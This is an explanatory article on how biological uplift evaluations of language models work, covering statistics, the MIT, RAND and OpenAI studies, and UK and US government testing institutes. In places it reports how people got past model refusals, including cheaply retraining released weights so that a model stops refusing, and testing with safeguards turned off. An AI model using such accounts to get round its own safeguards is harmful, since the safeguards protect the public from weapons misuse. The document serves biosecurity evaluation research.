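# Biological uplift evaluations of language models and the government partnerships that conduct them

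## What an uplift evaluation measures

A biological uplift evaluation tests whether a language model makes people better at tasks relevant to a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models use these evaluations when deciding how to release a new one, and government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also test models for dangerous abilities. Several developers have published policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Researchers began comparing people with and without chatbots in 2023, mostly through written exercises, and later moved some of the work into laboratories.

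Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to a model, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who would have found the textbook anyway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable.

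The term is sometimes used more loosely. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) use "capability uplift" for the ability of AI systems to do research tasks faster and with less human expertise, which is a property of the system rather than its user. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer because some studies find no improvement.

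Researchers usually assign people at random to work with a model or in a control group without it, because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice. They treat the average difference between the groups as the effect of the model. They can also compare each person's work with and without the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, used both methods. Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, while others wrote one without it and revised it with the model on a second day. The two measures moved in opposite directions in at least one of the weapon categories studied. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could be partly due to the extra day.

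Uplift is different from what a model can do alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several leading models and a set of hard biology problems. The models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, because the novices were poor at elicitation, or getting a model to perform at its best. A model's score alone can also understate what a person could achieve with it, since a person can question several models for hours and check one against another, while a typical test puts each question to a model once. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, reviewers gave expert-level ratings to the model's instruction in 19% of the biological cases, yet the biological plans were not materially better than what people managed with a search engine.

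### Four kinds of evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, divides biological evaluations into benchmarks and red-teaming, which test the model, and controlled studies, which test its effect on people. Researchers run the controlled studies using either written and on-screen tasks or laboratory work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to a model, with no human user. Evaluators can easily repeat it on each new model, which they cannot do with a human trial. But experts write the questions, in technical vocabulary. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices, point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a beginner may not know what to ask next and may not recognise a wrong answer. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not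 whether a beginner could get it out.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They converse with the model, follow up on its answers and try to get past its refusals, so they find failures that no fixed list of questions would have anticipated. Because the exercise includes no comparison, a worrying answer extracted by a virologist shows that the model can produce it, but not whether someone without the virologist's training could have extracted it or whether an hour of searching would have turned up the same thing. Gupta and colleagues describe such findings as existence proofs, which are useful for discovering a problem but a poor basis for estimating how much the model helps a population of users.

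Written-task trials compare people who use the model with a control group. Participants produce a plan, a protocol or a set of answers, and graders score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. Nobody handles anything dangerous, and the trials can be large. Gupta and colleagues drew on 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. However, these trials assess only a document. The experts in that study had to estimate how likely each plan was to work, and the study could not test whether their estimates were right. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), reports that many practitioners interviewed about uplift studies found written tasks "highly dubious" as stand-ins for a real threat.

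In a laboratory trial, participants do bench work and researchers measure the physical result. Only this kind of evaluation shows whether bad advice or clumsy handling makes the work fail, but it takes a long time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, concludes that nobody can run such a trial for every new model. It suggests running a few large trials, finding exactly where the models help, and building benchmarks around those points. Even a long trial covers only part of the work. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, so their results do not show whether a novice could set one up or obtain the materials.

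### The choices that fix what a result means

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift estimates directly across these different kinds of study. Even two trials of the same kind may measure different things, because each depends on decisions its designers made before it began.

Uplift studies differ most in the type of attacker they consider. A novice has little or no laboratory experience, and an expert has doctoral-level or equivalent training in a relevant field, but the exact criteria vary between studies. Hong and colleagues admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For their biological scenario, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in the life sciences and excluded anyone with a degree in them. These two groups may benefit differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university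 biology could gain more than complete beginners, because they ask sharper questions and can judge the answers, while experts in the field mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A well-funded state programme might gain little in relative terms but still do more with a small gain than a lone individual could.

Evaluators cannot recruit actual terrorists, so they use students and laboratory staff, who have different motives and may be less persistent. Pay and bonuses can simulate a terrorist's motivation to some extent.

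The result of an uplift evaluation depends on which tools the control group can use. Control groups usually get ordinary internet access, but search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, and a determined participant can consult a chatbot at home. For this reason, Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's devices and network. Comparison with a control group that has no AI measures everything that models have added since they appeared, while comparison with a group that has last year's models measures something closer to marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline keeps rising and every new model can look like a small step while the total change grows large.

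Then there is the proxy task, a safe task that researchers choose because it needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. Romero-Severson and colleagues list five properties of a good proxy, in order of importance:

- Safety: no hazard can arise, even through a participant's mistakes.
- Resolution: very few people in the control group can complete the task, since a task that most people manage without a model leaves no room to see improvement.
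- Representativeness: the task resembles something the imagined attacker would have to do, with equipment that attacker could plausibly have.
- Segmentation: the task divides into parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.
- Objectivity: instruments settle the result where possible, instead of an observer's impression.

These properties conflict. The Los Alamos group doubts that anyone can find a task that is both resolving and representative without very extensive pilot work. A proxy also covers only one of many routes. Finding no uplift on one technique is not evidence about techniques the trial left out, and Paskov and colleagues report that readers of such studies tend to forget this.

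The length of a study affects its results because participants learn as they go. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest problems, while Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A short study may miss a skill that takes a month to develop, but a long one gives participants more chances to share tips across groups. The developer may also update the model during a long study, so that early and late participants in effect use different models.

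Participants' experience with chatbots may also affect the result. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one today but a lot after six months of use. Most of the practitioners that McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought a study meant to measure the most a model can do should train its participants or recruit experienced users. If only the model group is trained, the training may also teach some biology and inflate the difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training everyone before random assignment.

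Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with refusals and filters active estimates how much help an ordinary customer could get from the product, while a trial without them estimates how much the underlying model could help someone who had found a way past them. A low result with safeguards on could mean that the model has little relevant knowledge, or that it has a lot but refused to provide it. A developer would need to respond differently in each case, and readers can't tell the two apart if the report omits the setting.

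Finally, an evaluation needs an outcome to measure. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the imagined attacker. They suggest that success or failure within a time limit may be enough for a lone amateur, while the quantity produced might matter more for a more specific aim. Gupta and colleagues scored each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. They counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, and they applied this standard both to plans written from scratch and to revised plans. Graders can work without knowing who had the model, but participants always know, so their expectations may account for some of any measured effect.

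### Reading the numbers

In an invented trial, 200 novices attempt a proxy task, half with a model and half with internet search alone. Six of the 100 with the model succeed, as do two of the 100 without it. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, or 6% ÷ 2% = 3. The absolute gain is 6% − 2% = 4 percentage points.

If success rises from 2% to 6%, "the model triples success" and "the model adds four percentage points" are both correct, but either can mislead. The risk ratio is also 3 for a rise from 20% to 60%, or from one in a million to three in a million. The ratio is unstable when successes are few. If the 2% represents two successes in a control group of 100, one more would lower the ratio to 2, and one fewer would raise it to 6. The ratio also has a ceiling, which is 2 when half the control group succeeds.

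An absolute gain doesn't show the starting point. A gain of four points could take a group's success rate from 50% to 54%, which barely changes who can do the task, or from 2% to 6%, which triples the expected number of successes. A cut-off in points can miss the second change. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the rule that Gupta and colleagues used requires a gain of ten points. McCaslin and colleagues use 30 in sample text for an imaginary developer. A four-point gain would fall below both cut-offs.

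There is also the matter of luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. For a risk ratio, the usual method works with logarithms. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, and its standard error here is

√(1/2 − 1/100 + 1/6 − 1/100) ≈ 0.80.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from roughly 0.6 to 14.5. A similar calculation for the absolute gain gives −1.4 to +9.4 points. The data are compatible with a model that slightly lowers people's success rate and with one that multiplies it by fourteen. The interval is wide because only eight of the 200 participants succeeded. If the model made no difference, six or more of those eight successes would still fall in the model group by chance about 14% of the time.

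Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true success rates are 2% without the model and 6% with it, a trial with 100 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference, at the conventional 5% level, only about 17% of the time with the exact test that suits small counts, or about 30% by a rougher approximation. Most such trials would find no significant difference even though the model triples the success rate. Raising the power to 80% would require around 400 people in each group. In the study by Hong and colleagues, so few novices finished the core sequence of tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

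Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing because people vary so much and the outcomes are so hard to measure. They propose instead recording in detail what participants do, which mistakes they make, and where the model helps or confuses them. This seems like the right way to learn how uplift happens, but it is less useful to a developer whose policy depends on a threshold, because the developer has to decide whether the model has crossed it. For that decision, an interval estimate is more informative than whether the result is statistically significant, because it shows how large an effect the study has not ruled out.

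### Why nobody measures the real outcome

The outcome of concern is a working weapon, but researchers cannot ask volunteers to make one. Gupta and colleagues call the resulting artificiality an irreducible property of this research. There were also no real cases to study as of February 2026, when Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place. The article noted that the deadliest biological attack in modern American history was still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. It also reported that most evaluations focus on designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory, so researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well.

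Each study measures a stand-in, and people disagree about what the results imply. Early sceptics held that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, answered in the Transformer piece that getting all the information in one synthesised reply is very different from trying, and probably failing, to assemble it yourself. But someone who has all the information still has to carry out the work.

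Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or recognizing unhealthy cells at a glance. Romero-Severson and colleagues hold that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often a lack of skill more than a lack of knowledge, and they reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in what someone can actually do at the bench. If people can learn such skill only by practicing alongside those who already have it, a model that had mastered the whole published literature could still leave a novice about as incapable as before. If a model that patiently explains each failure can replace part of that apprenticeship, its written expertise can start to give the novice practical ability. Tacit knowledge became the central question because the two views imply similar results on a written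 test but different results at the bench.

Some benchmarks try to test this kind of knowledge with troubleshooting questions, in which the model must work out why an experiment failed. These questions can cover only the part of that knowledge that an expert has managed to write down.

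## 2023 to early 2024: the first comparisons of chatbots with web search

The earliest experiments had no control group. In a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), students without scientific training tried to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that three groups of three or four people spent an hour questioning GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and several other chatbots. In that time the chatbots suggested four candidate pathogens, outlined how scientists produce viruses in a laboratory, pointed to published methods and offered ideas about obtaining materials and outside help, and they refused few requests.

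Soice and colleagues predicted from this that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. But they conceded that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process, and that none of the four pathogens was especially likely to cause a pandemic if someone released it on purpose.

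No group spent the hour with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much information the chatbots added beyond web search. The students could also run searches on their own devices, and they had already heard experts lecture on biological risk. The paper, which describes itself as "a qualitative classroom exercise", relies on what each group reported at the end of the hour, the kind of evidence that red-teaming produces. It recommends, among other measures, that outside specialists evaluate new models before their public release.

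A second MIT group compared two versions of a model with each other, rather than a model with web search. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, including to stop it refusing requests. The researchers asked 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to work out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Participants questioned both Meta's Llama 2, the largest model with public weights at the time, and a version that other developers had retrained to answer everything.

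Participants pretended to have murderous intentions and had to state them openly. Gopal and colleagues reasoned that a future model with excellent safeguards would refuse any dangerous request. To imitate such a model with an existing one, they had participants make requests so blatant that even weak safeguards would catch them. The original Llama 2 almost always refused, while the retrained version nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found the retrained version much more useful. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, whereas training a model of that size from scratch would cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million.

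No participant gathered all the necessary information on the researchers' checklist in one to three hours, though one came close. The researchers then questioned the retrained model themselves and found that it could supply every missing item if asked the right question. This is limited evidence that the model could help a novice, because knowing the right question is part of what a novice lacks. The participants also wasted a lot of time on invented references and false statements, which the researchers could recognise and ignore.

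This comparison supports the conclusion that safeguards reduce the help a model gives and that people with the weights can cheaply remove them. It doesn't measure uplift, because every participant used both models and could also search the web, and no group had the web alone. The paper's warning about future models also depends on extrapolation, since it says that publishing the weights of current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good.

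### RAND's red teams

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, added the missing control group in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). They had 15 teams of three, called cells, play malicious groups planning a biological attack. The main experiment used 12 of these, the "red" cells. The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each to three red cells. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, identified in the report only as "LLM A" or "LLM B".

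RAND suggested that each red cell include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each cell had seven weeks to write an operational plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores for each plan, and scored the plans again. The researchers combined the average score for biological feasibility, *b*, with the average for operational feasibility, *o*, into a viability score, √(*b* × *o*). This formula penalises lopsided plans, since an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

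The average scores of the red cells were as follows.

| Score out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Taken together, the cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on viability than the cells without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan came close to a 7, the lowest score rated satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully assist in planning a biological attack.

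With only twelve plans, though, the study could detect only large effects. The researchers estimate that it could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect a difference of 0.22 points. Working back from their test statistic gives a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. A true gain of 0.8 would have moved the average plan from the "untenable" part of the scale into the "problematic" part. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from these two models, but it is also consistent with a modest one.

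Refusals also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, so its cells went back to searching the web. One reported that they had "defaulted to using Google instead". A group that barely uses its model for the hard parts of a task will naturally score about the same as a group without one. LLM B answered more readily, but its cells lost time getting past its refusals and checking its claims, and it gave useful information only in small pieces. Because RAND did not test any model without safeguards, the study measured how much two guarded products helped and is weaker evidence of what the underlying models knew.

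Partway through, the researchers added a "black" cell to test how much the refusals mattered. Its members were skilled at getting past refusals but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24 for viability, the highest of all 15 cells. However, only four specialists scored it, and they did so without the two-day discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it below the best red-cell plan, which scored 5.11. Judging by the chat logs, the black cell seems to have owed its score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. This is some evidence against the idea that the model would have been very helpful without its refusals, though it comes from only three people.

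Two further cells, whose members knew operations but little about biology or language models, had access to a model, but their plans ranked last and third from last. Mouton and colleagues inferred that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model. They had no similar cells working without a model, so they could not tell whether the models had helped these beginners.

### OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific test 100 people

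OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared at the end of the same month. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI worked with specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, to run a larger trial in which people worked individually. They recruited 50 experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4.

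The researchers divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent. Each participant attempted one written task per stage, in random order. Each task concerned a different process and a different agent, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the typical participant finished in about three.

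OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. The trial therefore cannot show whether experts gain more from a model than students do, because any greater improvement among the experts could be due to their training or to their less restricted model.

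The researchers used five outcome measures:

- Accuracy: whether the answer included all the key steps, on a scale from 1 to 10.
- Completeness: whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps, on the same scale.
- Innovation: whether it contained new approaches, also from 1 to 10.
- Time: how long the participant took.
- Difficulty: how hard the participant found the task, from 1 to 10.

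An outside specialist in virology scored the first three against a rubric, without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist checked the scores. For accuracy, someone who missed a preliminary step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, because the error would have stopped the work. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that under this rule, a person who makes one early mistake and gets everything else right can score about the same as a person who found nothing.

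With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The model did not save time, and the researchers saw no trend in innovation or difficulty. They were cautious about the gain in completeness, because language models write long answers and people searching the web do not always write down every relevant detail they find. None of the differences was statistically significant under OpenAI's chosen test, and the company called the result "at most a mild uplift".

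OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, which it treated as a level of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but the numbers were small and the differences were again not statistically significant. On one of the five tasks, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five successful experts would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time by chance.

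### The dispute over statistical significance

Whether OpenAI had found an effect depended partly on the choice of statistical method. At the usual 5% cut-off, a test has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. The trial had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants. Testing every combination would take 50 comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

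The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. For 50 comparisons, a result would count as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. This reduces statistical power. By a standard approximation, a comparison of two groups of 25 people has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations if the cut-off is 0.05 and the test looks only for improvement, as OpenAI's did. With a cut-off of 0.001, the gain would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI applied the correction and found nothing significant. It added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction.

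Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, focused on this footnote in an essay published soon afterwards. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He thought OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test of total accuracy. In his view the company had, probably by accident, done the reverse of running test after test until something looks significant, and had made a real effect look like no effect. He called for a follow-up with more experts and a single test, registered in advance and left uncorrected.

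Marcus also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by luck only once in 32 times if each task were an independent coin toss. This consistency is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than that figure implies, because the same 50 people did all five tasks. If random assignment had happened to put slightly stronger experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to lead on every task.

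The case for the correction is that OpenAI measured five outcomes in two groups and examined each task separately. Choosing total accuracy as the outcome that matters after seeing all those results brings back the problem the correction was supposed to solve. Marcus could plausibly reply that accuracy was always the natural main outcome. A plan that named the main outcome before the trial would have settled the matter, so his demand for advance registration is the strongest part of his essay.

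OpenAI's report partly agrees with the criticism. It says that common statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, but that a missed danger could do much more harm in an evaluation meant as a tripwire. It also interprets the results as indicating that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". The two sides therefore disagreed less about the data than the argument over the correction suggests. Marcus objected mainly that the result was likely to reassure the public, and he quoted a Bloomberg report that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk.

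Agreement on a test would not have settled whether a gain of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI said it did not know what size of gain would be dangerous. The gain is a little under 10% of the scoring range, so it would narrowly miss the standard for a material gain that Gupta and colleagues adopted two years later. Marcus thought it was large, and argued that even a tiny effect could matter enormously in this field because a single malicious expert who gets past the last obstacle could be enough. His point about the stakes is fair, but a written test cannot show where the last obstacle is.

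### The sceptical reading and what has overtaken it

The RAND and OpenAI studies gave sceptics a reasonable case in early 2024. Both were trials with control groups, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. The most troubling answers in RAND's chat logs generally repeated what was already on public websites. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous material an ordinary search could turn up, including step-by-step methods. Yet a terrorism database cited by Mouton and colleagues lists only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 attacks over about 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. Sceptics could infer that something other than access to information was holding attackers back.

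Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They stressed the convenience of chatbots, as Jasper Götting later did, and did not claim that chatbots reveal secrets. They added that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. None of the four studies could show whether a chatbot would make anyone more inclined to attempt an attack, because their participants had instructions to plan one.

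Some interpretations of the results also went beyond what the studies could support. Walsh objects that RAND, when it published its final report, concluded that chatbots do not increase the danger of such an attack by a terrorist or other non-state group, although the study had examined only the ability to write a plan. The report itself is more careful in places, and says that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh made a similar criticism of OpenAI's summary, since its trial had tested access to information and not the creation of a threat.

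At the end of the year, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. It cites the MIT classroom exercise and work on AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures and is a different kind of system from chatbots.

The claim that a chatbot adds little to a web search on written and computer-based tasks is now out of date. RAND tested models from summer 2023 and left open whether the next generation would do better. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published, Brent and McKelvey (2025) called for benchmarks that test whether a model can guide a user through the key elements of success, and warned that better benchmarks might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Trials in 2026 found much larger gains on some written and computer-based tasks than OpenAI had found with GPT-4.

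Several of the weaknesses that held participants back in 2023 were limitations of that year's products. LLM B delivered its information in small pieces, and the retrained Llama 2 made up references. OpenAI had switched off GPT-4's web browsing and data analysis for security reasons, and acknowledged that these tools could have made the model noticeably more useful. A null result under these conditions is weak evidence about a model that can search, read and check sources for itself.

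The sceptics' argument about practical work has held up better. OpenAI suggested that a lack of laboratory access or of expertise in fields such as microbiology was more likely to stop would-be attackers than a lack of information. It added that wider access to laboratories that carry out experiments remotely could change this. None of these early studies could test the suggestion, because their participants only asked questions and wrote answers. Los Alamos and OpenAI would later have novices do laboratory work.

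## 2023 to 2024: government institutes begin testing unreleased models

OpenAI chose the tasks, statistical test and wording of the conclusion for its own trial. Outsiders such as Marcus could criticise the analysis but could not repeat the experiment, because only OpenAI had the version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions.

The British government had already raised this problem in general terms. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) observed that leading companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced models themselves, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It wanted some evaluations to be "independent of commercial pressures". A company that finds its own model dangerous may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards, so it has a reason to prefer reassuring results even if its staff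 act in good faith. UK AISI has also argued that outside testers can decide for themselves which risks to examine.

DSIT also argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these require very sensitive information. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which obstacles have stopped people, and governments classify some of what they know about this. A developer can hire biosecurity specialists, as OpenAI did from Gryphon Scientific, but it cannot give them access to classified information. This is a good reason for governments to test models for weapons knowledge, but a weaker reason for them to test ordinary laboratory knowledge, which any university biologist could assess.

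### The British institute

The UK prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the science secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened a week later, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as the permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had begun work about four months earlier. At the summit, leading AI companies and a number of countries backed joint testing of the next generation of models.

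DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute had no power over developers and relied on them for access to unreleased models, which limits how independent such an evaluator can be.

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) set out four kinds of test. Automated question sets would give a broad but shallow first impression of a model, and experts would use the results to decide where to probe it by hand. The other two were human uplift evaluations and tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions using software. The institute had about two dozen researchers and could not test everything, so it chose models by estimating their risk from rough indicators, such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

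UK AISI also described early research on misuse, in which chatbots and web search often gave users broadly the same information, though chatbots were sometimes faster. In a few uses, a chatbot's coaching and troubleshooting seemed to offer something that search did not, but chatbots were wrong so often that they could leave a novice worse off. These findings are consistent with the RAND and OpenAI trials, but they are hard to weigh against them because the institute gave no figures for the comparison. It did report that language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

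By early 2024, UK AISI had tested one advanced model before its release, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. In April, the institute tested publicly available models on subjects including chemistry and biology.

### Executive Order 14110 and the American institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days before the British institute opened. The order (Federal Register, 2023) applies many of its provisions to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that pose serious security risks. Its examples of these risks include substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is close to the idea of novice uplift.

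The order divided the work among several departments. It gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tools and testing facilities for evaluating AI models, and required it to carry out the plan as far as law and funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical or certain other threats. They also had to be able to assess the somewhat more capable systems that developers would soon build. The department does much of its security research at its national laboratories, though these clauses do not name them.

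The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, had to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous abilities, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to consult outside experts and assess how people might misuse AI to develop or produce such weapons.

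The order also required the Commerce Department to make developers report the results of their own red-teaming. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, these reports had to include any findings on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

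These provisions gave the government a right to information but did not oblige companies to hand over unreleased models for testing. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists the order as revoked on 20 January 2025.

Access came through voluntary agreements instead. After the order, the government set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST to develop tests and guidelines (NIST, 2024). In August 2024 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Further agreements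 followed from 2025, when the government also renamed the institute.

### From agreement to publication

The American and British institutes conducted their first joint tests in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and then on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute tested the models separately, but the two cooperated on methods and on interpreting the results.

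Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the evaluators access to the model for a limited time. The kind of access matters because, as RAND's experience showed, evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state in their report on o1 that they tested a version without the full set of safeguards OpenAI planned for the public product.

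Evaluators do not always get this sort of access. UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release earlier in 2024. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argues that the institute probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The post contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which let outside testers turn safety filters down or off. Anthropic's omission is weak evidence that the access was shallow, but the concern is reasonable because an evaluator who cannot get past refusals may miss abilities that determined users later find.

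To prepare the tests, the staff then tried early versions on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have held the model back. They adjusted the prompts and the surrounding software before running the full tests. The early version of o1 often made mistakes when using software tools, so the staff added simple ways for it to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so the staff returned to the practice tasks, fixed what they could and ran everything again.

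All this is elicitation, and the institutes probably could have taken it further. They spent much less on each task than a person would have charged to do it, and they expected the public to find better techniques after release.

They also ran the same tests on models that were already available, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. This comparison is relevant to marginal risk, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024), in their report on Claude, warn against treating it as a reliable ranking. They had tuned their software mainly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This could have exaggerated the new model's lead over OpenAI's models, which is a better error in a safety test than understating it.

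A computer can grade multiple-choice answers, but open-ended work usually needs graders who know the field. In the cybersecurity part of the o1 test, specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' actions. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the models could do in real operations. The institutes describe no similar outside review for biology, where US AISI relied on an answer key.

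The institutes gave their initial findings to each developer privately before release. UK AISI does not guarantee that such feedback is accurate, and the company decides whether to release the model. The arrangement did not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to act on the findings.

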